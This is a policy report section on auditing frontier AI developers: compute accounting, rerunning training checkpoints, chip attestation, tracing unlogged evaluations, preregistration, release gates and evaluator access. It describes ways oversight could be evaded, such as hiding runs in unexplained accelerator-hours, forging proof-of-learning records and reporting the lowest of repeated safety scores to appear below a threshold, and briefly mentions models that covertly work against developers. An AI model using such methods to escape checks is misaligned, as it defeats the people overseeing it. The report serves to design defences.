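A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries, but a large training run also leaves evidence outside the log. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and produces weights that depend on the data and settings. Comparing the log with hardware use can expose unlogged runs, and comparing it with the weights can expose runs the company described inaccurately.

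### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means matching hardware use against the activities a company says it carried out. A convenient unit is the accelerator-hour, one AI chip available for one hour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the industry already bills by the accelerator-hour.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that speed for NVIDIA's H100 chip. Suppose also that training uses 40% of the full speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and that the law places special duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the end of a 30-day month, the developer's log accounts for 68 million accelerator-hours.

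| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 100,000 × 24 × 30 | 72 million |
| Hours unexplained | 72 million − 68 million | 4 million |
| Operations per chip per hour | 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations the gap could hold | 4 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | about 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the legal threshold | 5.76 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁶ | under 6% |
| Months needed to reach the threshold | 10²⁶ ÷ 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 17.4 |

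This month's unexplained hours alone are too few to have trained a model above the threshold. If the same number went unexplained every month, however, the total could be enough for such a run by the eighteenth month. A reviewer therefore has to keep a running total of unexplained hours.

A gap of under 6% would still be enough compute to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 18 times, going by Shavit's figure of 3.14 × 10²³ operations for one run. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes far less compute. Compute accounting can rule out a secret run at frontier scale, but a dangerous fine-tune or a short evaluation would easily fit in the gap, so those need other checks.

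The result also depends on the assumed 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. At 90%, the same 4 million hours could yield 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer could reach the threshold in the eighth month. A cautious reviewer should assume that a company hiding a run would run it efficiently.

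### Checking the hours that the log explains

The 68 million hours come from the developer's own log, so the reviewer has to check them too. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The reviewer can use the number of operations in a logged job to work out how many hours an efficient cluster would need. A training run of 4.32 × 10²⁵ operations would account for 30 million accelerator-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 24 million at 50%, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training. Assuming 50% instead of 40% would therefore increase the unexplained hours from 4 million to 10 million, even if nobody had hidden anything. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a level that is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer to reach it.

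Reviewers can also estimate operations from the chips' power use, but the conversion rate depends on the type of work, the chip's temperature and how worn it is. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A reviewer who didn't allow for this would wrongly conclude that the log left out 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

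Finally, the reviewer can compare power use over time with the pattern the logged job should produce, for example by running the job on similar hardware. Researchers still need to find out how easily a developer could imitate that pattern.

A developer could defeat any of these checks by logging jobs it never ran, so the reviewer also has to rerun a random sample of the logged jobs.

### Hardware lists and meters

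Accounting for one cluster is of little use if the developer trained the model on another. If the developer in the example had also rented 10,000 accelerators for the month, it would have had another 7.2 million accelerator-hours, nearly twice the gap. The list of hardware therefore has to come from someone other than the developer and include rented capacity.

Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each high-end AI chip, which a group of governments would maintain by tracking chips from factory to buyer. This looked feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips. But a company that rents chips wouldn't appear in a directory of owners, so the reviewer would also need cloud providers' customer records. Undeclared data centres are harder to find, and the options Baker and colleagues list include whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.

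Someone also has to measure how heavily the known hardware is used, without relying on the developer alone. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power supply to each server, in packaging that would reveal tampering, with cameras as a further safeguard. Inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more accurate but may require changes to the server design.

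The developer may also distrust the meters, since they could collect more data than the two sides agreed to. Baker and colleagues adopt a solution from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read their devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. The owner could also examine a random sample of the meters to check that they have no other function.

Meters would help in the example. If they showed that chips had been idle for 3 million of the 4 million unexplained hours, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the remaining million, or 1.4% of the threshold. The developer could log idle time itself, but without meters the reviewer would have to trust that log.

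*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters inside the chips that would count clock cycles or something similar. Chipmakers would have to build and secure these meters. The paper also lists signs that distinguish frontier training from other work, such as the number of chips, a steady load near the peak and the way the chips exchange data.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

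Compute accounting might show that a run used 30 million compute hours, but not that the run produced the released model or used the data in the log. To check that, a reviewer can repeat part of the training. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step follows from the current weights, the next batch of data and the settings. A reviewer who starts from a saved checkpoint and uses the same data and settings should therefore get nearly the same next checkpoint.

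*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for checking a logged training run. The developer saves the starting weights, the intermediate weights at intervals and the order in which training used the data. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them and compares the results with the saved weights. In the paper's experiments, this worked despite random variation across hardware and software.

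Rerunning only a sample of the training makes the check practical, but the verifier may miss small falsifications. Suppose a run has 100 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier reruns 10 at random. If the developer falsified 50 stretches, the verifier has a better than 99.9% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer falsified five, the chance is about 42%.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check outsourced training. In an ownership dispute, their method only has to stop a thief who wants to spend less than the original training cost. Shavit points out that a developer hiding a rule violation has the true records and might spend more than the original cost to produce false ones.

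Shavit's 2023 scheme is designed for this harder case. The chips' built-in software occasionally saves a hash of the weights in memory, at random times so that the developer can't prepare. The developer separately saves a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. The two sides then rerun parts of the recorded training on a small cluster that both trust. The cluster has no outside connection, so the developer's data stay private.

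The paper estimates, without experiments, how many chips inspectors would have to examine. The table gives the figures for a company with 100,000 H100 chips, if the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run, in operations | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ (a projected model) | 60 |

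These estimates are based on each chip saving a hash about every ten days, and they cover runs at least twice the listed size. Sixty inspections a year is modest, but chipmakers would have to issue built-in software that saves the hashes and that the developer can't replace.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests a related approach on language models. The developer hands over the training data, the code and the checkpoints. It also has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing one item would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't choose a convenient dataset after training.

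The verifier recomputes that hash. A model does noticeably better on text it has just trained on, so the verifier then runs each checkpoint on 1% of the text from the preceding stretch and checks for this effect. If a stretch looks suspicious, the verifier reruns it. The rerun passes if the distance between the original and rerun final weights is small compared with how far the weights moved during the stretch. For example, if the weights moved 10 units in the original and 10.2 in the rerun, and the final weights are 0.5 apart, the error is 0.5 divided by the average movement of 10.1, or about 5%.

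The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and others used models with up to 1 billion parameters. The side effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. The new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns.

The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 15 million times fewer than 10²⁶. The method can't detect small additions of data, and the verifier needs hardware comparable to the developer's. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data aren't known in advance, which is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is now a large part of training frontier models.

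According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that proofs in some early proof-of-learning schemes could be forged with little compute. Choi and colleagues report that their defences address the published attacks, but they call their tests an "opening proposal" and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### Chips that sign a report of what they run

Hardware attestation could reduce the need for reruns. It relies on a trusted execution environment, in which the chip isolates a program so that even the operator of the machine can't read or alter it. When the program loads, the chip signs a hash of it, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. A reviewer can then compare this hash with the hash of the training program in the log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version by EQTY in which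 the signatures also cover data and code that the developer loads later. With detailed logs, an auditor can check that the software ran as claimed.

The main obstacle to using confidential computing for these checks has been scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that the technology suited checks on a single accelerator but not frontier training runs, because it didn't yet work across several accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between accelerators in the same system. This partly solves the problem, but a frontier run needs many such systems working together.

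Older accelerators need a workaround, such as the one in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), where a trusted ordinary processor keeps the model's state and spot-checks calculations done by fast, untrusted accelerators. The paper covers training that limits what a model can reveal about individual records, but the same method might suit other kinds of training.

Attestation is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the chip, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that its version resists sophisticated tampering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users therefore have to trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware. A developer that trains in its own data centres has full physical access to its chips. If it rents, another company controls the building, so rented capacity may be easier to attest, though it may be harder to list. However, some large cloud providers also invest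 in the developers they serve.

Attestation also can't show that the developer handed over every report. Baker and colleagues suggest that each signed report state how much computing the job used. The reports would then have to add up to the cluster's total, so withholding one would leave a gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the same reasoning to let a developer prove that it hasn't trained a model above some threshold, without revealing the details of its work.

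### What reviewers can use now

Published assessments differ on how ready verification methods are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and puts the time needed at under a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as technically challenging, and the two highest assurance levels, which depend on it, as not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues, who studied agreements between rival states, expect that states could get around both chip-based methods and external sensors until research advances substantially. But a domestic regulator may be able to accept weaker evidence, because it can also question staff, demand documents and punish false statements.

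The simplest version of this check needs no new technology. A developer can reconcile its log each month with the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and an auditor can check the totals against cloud invoices and electricity bills. For each large run, the developer can save checkpoints, settings and the order of the data, and give hashes of them to an outside party. An auditor could then choose a few stretches of training and watch the developer rerun them on its own machines. These checks would offer weak protection against deliberate deception, but they would catch careless records. The developer would have to keep every checkpoint until the audit ends, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

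Other steps depend on companies the developer doesn't control. Cloud providers would have to disclose how much capacity each developer rented, which they must already know for billing, and let auditors install meters. Chipmakers would have to disclose sales and make attestation work across whole clusters. A regulator could reasonably start with the rental records, because they require no new hardware.

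Researchers are still working out how to prove that a frontier model came from its logged training, especially when the training included reinforcement learning, and how to do so without exposing the developer's data and weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports trials of secure hardware, but only for evaluations, not for training. Software tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas on H100 chips to keep both sides' material private, but the tests covered only small systems outside production.

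## Finding evaluations and decisions that were never logged

Compute accounting can't reveal a short test. An evaluation that uses 1,000 accelerator-hours takes up only 0.0014% of the 72 million hours in the earlier example, and a meeting uses none. To find out whether a company omitted short tests or meetings from its log, a reviewer has to look for traces that people and software left for other reasons, such as calendar invitations and invoices.

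### Two directions of testing

Financial auditors face the same difficulty, because a company can leave a debt out of its accounts just as an AI developer can leave a test out of its logs. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, distinguishes a company's claim that its recorded transactions took place (occurrence) from its claim that none are missing (completeness).

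To test occurrence, the auditor picks an entry from the log, such as a score of 38% on 14 March, and looks for the transcripts, the job record and the person who signed it. If none of these exist, the entry is probably false. Auditors test completeness by tracing. They pick a record from outside the log, such as a job in the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips), and look for its entry in the log.

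An auditor who works only from the log could find every entry accurate and still miss the tests that nobody logged. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, makes this point about accounts and suggests looking for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. METR's investigators did something similar after the Hugging Face breach, when they picked messages from the agents' board and checked whether OpenAI's transcripts covered the senders.

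Medical researchers have used tracing to measure how much goes missing. Drug companies that want approval in the US must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files can serve as an outside list. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) searched medical journals for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants listed in these files. Journal articles agreed with the FDA's conclusions for all 15 positive trials, but for only 7 of the 15 negative ones. For one drug, vilazodone, both positive trials appeared in journals, but none of the five negative ones did. A reader could have checked the two published trials in detail without suspecting that the other five existed.

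A frontier developer has several sources that could play the part of the FDA's files.

| Outside source | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Evaluation runs without a log entry | Runs on machines that the scheduler doesn't manage |
| Checkpoint store | Unlisted model versions, and who loaded them | Copies that someone moved elsewhere |
| Purchase records | Paid outside tests whose results never reached the log | Tests by the company's own staff |
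| Calendars | Release meetings without a decision record | Phone calls and chance conversations |
| Incident tickets | Warnings that nobody escalated, and decisions to wait | Problems that nobody reported |

Some of these sources are more trustworthy than others. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, so an auditor should ask a testing firm directly which tests it ran. The auditor also needs the right to see the internal sources. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors access to governance records, information on how the company allocates its computing, and staff interviews.

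Matching the two sides takes judgement, because most jobs on a scheduler aren't safety evaluations, and a meeting called "model sync" may or may not have decided anything. The company and its auditor therefore need to agree in advance on a written rule for what belongs in the log. The rule might cover any job that scores a checkpoint on dangerous skills and any meeting that ends with permission to proceed. Without one, the company can explain away each gap as the auditor finds it.

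### How many items to check

If 1% of the items on an outside list are missing from the log, the chance that 300 randomly chosen items are all in the log is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A random sample of 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one item missing from the log.

| Share of items missing from the log | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
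| 1% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

Random sampling is a good way to detect careless logging but is unlikely to catch a single deliberate omission. If the auditor finds nothing missing in a sample of 300 items, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the list is missing. But 1% of a 30,000-item list is 300 items, and if the company hid one damning test in that list, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including it.

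For this reason the auditor shouldn't rely on sampling alone. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine items individually when they can't justify the risk of missing one. At an AI developer, such items might include every job that used the release candidate in the month before launch and every meeting of the safety board. The PCAOB's standard on evidence also allows auditors to test all items when they can automate the test. A computer can easily compare every job number on the scheduler with the log. The auditor then needs sampling mainly for material that a person has to read, such as tickets, calendar entries and jobs that staff labelled as debugging.

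The arithmetic assumes that the auditor picks the items at random and recognises any omission among them. It also assumes that the company can't add missing entries after learning which items the auditor picked. To prevent such additions, the company should give the auditor the log's current hash before the auditor draws the sample.

Above all, the outside list has to be complete. If the company ran 200 evaluations on rented machines that its scheduler doesn't manage, neither a sample of 300 from the list nor a check of the whole list would find them. ACCA, an accountancy body, suggested in a December 2023 note that when a bank hasn't confirmed a client's balances, the auditor can watch the client log in to online banking and look for accounts nobody mentioned. Similarly, an auditor of an AI developer could watch an administrator open the company's accounts with each cloud provider. Hardware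 totals can also show whether the scheduler covers nearly all of the company's machines.

If the auditor finds omissions, they can estimate the total. Three missing items in a sample of 300 suggest about 300 in a list of 30,000, though the true number could be much lower or higher. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider the cause. Three entries that a new employee forgot to log are less concerning than three unlogged tests that all scored above the alarm threshold.

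### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns a popularity ranking, not safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model there and made only the best one public.

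"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, the study also collected random comparisons from the site from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. It counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43.

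To show that luck alone can raise the best of several scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect of submitting more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

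LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

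The operators are probably right that the simulation overstates the gain. Their point about overlapping margins of error is weaker, because a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. The operators don't deny that companies see scores that the public never does. They first responded that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, and the software developer Simon Willison complained that this skipped over the paper's point. Under the policy of September 2025, LMArena still privately gives companies the results for their unreleased models. If a company later releases one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

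Safety tests have no equivalent of those new votes, because the public doesn't retest a model's knowledge of biological weapons after release. The temptation is also to select low scores rather than high ones. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 dangerous questions correctly, and the company runs the test ten times. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 42% on average. If the company logged only that run, the model would appear well below a threshold of 50%.

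The leaderboard study isn't evidence that any developer has done this. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite it, say only that similar concerns might arise about safety in the future. They do note that some reports already give results only for models with safeguards in place. Such models can appear less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

### Designs that make omissions harder

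A developer can also set up its tools so that leaving something out takes deliberate effort. The simplest method is to give each evaluation the next number in a sequence when it starts. If the log goes from 212 to 214, someone has abandoned or removed run 213. But an evaluation that never received a number leaves no gap. ACCA criticises auditors who test sales records only by looking for gaps in the invoice numbers, since this merely confirms that the accounting system "can count". The method is much stronger if staff can't run an evaluation without a number, for example because the checkpoint store won't load a model for an unnumbered job.

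A company can go further by registering its evaluation plans with an outside party before any results exist. Each plan specifies which tests the company will run, on which model, with which settings, and what result would raise an alarm. Each must later lead to a result or a stated reason for dropping the test. The plans give an auditor another outside list to trace into the log. *Evaluation Cards* proposes an even earlier check, on whether evaluators registered the test's design before they built it.

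The best evidence for registration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if the trials had not been registered. The study can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things changed in medicine over the same decades.

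The case for registration may be stronger in AI because tests are so easy to rerun. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran the experiment in 2,430 configurations, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the configuration, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which configuration to use. Vaccaro's registration form therefore also requires researchers to disclose pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models they tried. Safety evaluations involve many of the same choices as the behavioural research she studied.

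A company could still run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by registering the test before the model is available. The protocol was tried on 14 existing models, registered on 25 March 2026, and then run on six models released later. A frontier developer could register its plan before the training run produces the checkpoint, and an auditor could confirm the order from the checkpoint's date in the log. The plan would have to cover every checkpoint the company considers for release, because otherwise staff could test several and report only the most convenient one.

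*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends registration for AI research, but acknowledges that it can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress. It also notes that AI research venues don't require it. Testers also need the freedom to follow up on behaviour that no plan anticipated. Vaccaro's form allows for this by separating planned tests of a hypothesis from exploration, whose results count as weaker evidence. A safety rule shouldn't discount exploratory results this way. If an unplanned test reveals a dangerous ability, the company should treat the result as a warning until further tests show otherwise.

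A release gate can catch missing decisions by refusing to release a model without a logged approval for the exact checkpoint. It can also require a result or a waiver for every registered plan, which would stop a company from quietly abandoning an unfavourable test. An auditor can check the gate by asking staff to try to release a dummy model without an approval, and can compare the models on sale with the approvals in the log.

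A gate covers only the routes that pass through it. The disputed test of GPT-4 in India went through Microsoft, so a gate on OpenAI's own website might not have blocked it. The company would also need gates on internal deployment and on the transfer of weights to partners. Staff should be able to override a gate in an emergency, but the override should automatically create a log entry. Gates can't detect a decision to do nothing, such as OpenAI's four-week wait before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. To enforce the rule that someone must sign for each delay, the system can prompt a named person whenever an incident ticket has been open for a set number of hours without a notification.

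Finally, staff can periodically sign a statement that nothing is missing from the log. The PCAOB warns auditors that asking a company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a safeguard works, and a signed general assurance is little better. A chief executive who signs for the whole company can't know about every test. Having each team leader sign for their own team and a fixed period, with a space to list exceptions, is more useful because the leader has to ask the team and is personally at risk if the statement is false. The auditor should still check that some of the team's jobs appear in the log.

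### Employees as a check

Some omissions leave no written trace, such as when two executives agree by phone to ignore a test result. Only they and perhaps a few colleagues know about the agreement, but somebody further down the company often knows something. For example, an internal OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

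Auditors can learn about unlogged evaluations and decisions by privately interviewing staff they choose themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists staff interviews among an internal auditor's sources. One useful question is which of last month's tests the person expects to be missing from the log. The answer isn't proof, but it can help the auditor decide which cluster or calendar to search.

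People will answer honestly only if they feel safe. In 2024, press reports revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Legal protection has since improved. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the public. But failing to log an evaluation isn't necessarily dangerous in itself, so someone who reports it may not be covered unless the law also makes the omission an offence.

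Another proposal is to pay bounties to people who disclose unrecorded activity, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI scheme could reward specific evidence, such as a job number or the date of a meeting, which an investigator can check against the scheduler or a calendar. It would need a law with substantial fines for omissions to fund the rewards. Many employees hold shares that could lose value if an omission came to light, so the reward would have to outweigh that possible loss. A bounty could also tempt someone to let a small omission grow before reporting it, unless the scheme paid more for early reports.

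A report with a job number can prove that an entry is missing, but even under a generous scheme, an absence of reports wouldn't prove that the log is complete, because staff may not have noticed an omission or may have been afraid to mention it. Companies also limit who can see their most sensitive tests, so very few people may know that a particular test took place. That number could shrink as AI agents take over more of the testing.

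## Who may read the record, and under what conditions

A record of safety decisions helps only if someone who is free to object to its contents reads it. Anthropic had the transcripts of its three incidents for months before its staff looked at them closely. But a complete record would also be useful to a thief, a rival company or a manager trying to find out who complained, so each reader should get only the part that their job requires. The table starts with the readers closest to the company.

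| Reader | Needs to see | Should not see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Nearly everything, including who opened which entry | Weights and weapons-test questions, outside a secured room | Check whether staff followed the rules, and tell the board |
| Board | Approvals, open waivers, accepted risks, dissent, full audit reports | Names of staff who spoke to auditors in confidence | Stop a release or replace managers |
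| Outside auditors | Decision records, samples of logs and transcripts, staff | Customer data | Publish a conclusion, or refuse to give one |
| Regulators | Whatever bears on a legal duty, without redactions | Personal data in bulk, copies of weights | Demand changes or impose penalties |
| Shareholders and courts | Board minutes and papers; in a lawsuit, any relevant record | Attack details, except under seal | Sue the directors, or decide the case |
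| Public | A summary of each release decision, and the log's hashes | Attack methods, personal details | Compare the summary with the system card |

### Internal audit and the board

Internal auditors check a company's own controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three ways to staff such a team. Employees can work within the company's existing security and learn how its systems operate, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share sensitive material with it, and the firm may want to sell the company consulting. In a mixed arrangement, a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in specialists for particular reviews and can keep the most sensitive files within the internal team. The paper favours keeping such an executive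 because the company can then adjust the mix of internal and outside auditors as its needs change.

How often to audit depends on what the auditors are examining. Most industries review high-risk areas once a year. Yearly reviews are frequent enough for decision rights, but tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date much faster. After an incident, a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Software can check access controls and logs continuously.

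Auditors also need to see how people behave, because policies and procedures show only what a company intended. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and rules for handling incidents, yet it left known security flaws unpatched. Staff interviews and incident records can reveal gaps between policy and practice.

The paper proposes two tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and governance documents through the company's ordinary systems. Technical auditors would study weights and dangerous-capability tests in a "clean room", where the computers have no outside connection and block copying and screen capture. Board minutes, which show who made the decisions, carry a relatively low security risk according to the paper, though disclosing them could embarrass the company.

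Directors need to see the decision records as well as the chief executive's account of them. If OpenAI's board had been able to look up release approvals in 2023, it could have checked whether anyone had approved the disputed launch in India. Directors should also be able to ask internal audit for the evidence behind an entry without going through management.

### Four levels of outside audit

An outside auditor's conclusion can be no more reliable than the auditor's access allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The readiness dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume large investments soon afterwards.

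| Level | Main records opened | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; organisation chart; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
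| AAL-2, months | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
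| AAL-4, continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across all systems and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain but small for a frontier developer. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as two days of OpenAI's search through its old data for incidents. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. The paper estimates that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

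For decision records, the most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose five test scores ranged from 31% to 52%, reports only the average of 42.4%. An AAL-1 auditor would run separate tests but largely trust the company's account of its own results. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, read the release checklist and ask staff why the average was the score that counted. That auditor would have a good chance of finding the 52% if staff had logged it. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so an unlogged run could escape notice.

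This scheme includes tamper-evident logging only at AAL-4, as part of a system that covers the company's whole infrastructure. An externally anchored hash chain for approvals and waivers alone costs almost nothing, and there is no good reason to wait until 2027.

The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. Withholding decision records would then no longer be the safe choice, because the company would get a worse report.

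### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since set quite different terms for that access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

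OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger assignments, with six people for four months. The table compares that assignment with METR's position at Anthropic.

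| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, with related training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope; the internal messaging system, Slack |
| Contact with staff | Open | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
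| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes these terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the question a decision record can best help answer.

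OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a first phase, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

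Anthropic has come much closer to what it promised, but an evaluator on its terms probably couldn't read legally privileged material, which is mostly confidential exchanges with lawyers. This gap matters for audit trails. One dispute over OpenAI's early releases, for example, was about whether its legal team had decided that a model could skip the safety board. The log should therefore have a separate entry giving the outcome, such as the model's exemption from review, and the name of the manager who relied on the legal advice. The lawyers' reasoning can stay private.

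Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. With a searchable log of decisions, they could start with the waivers and disputed approvals.

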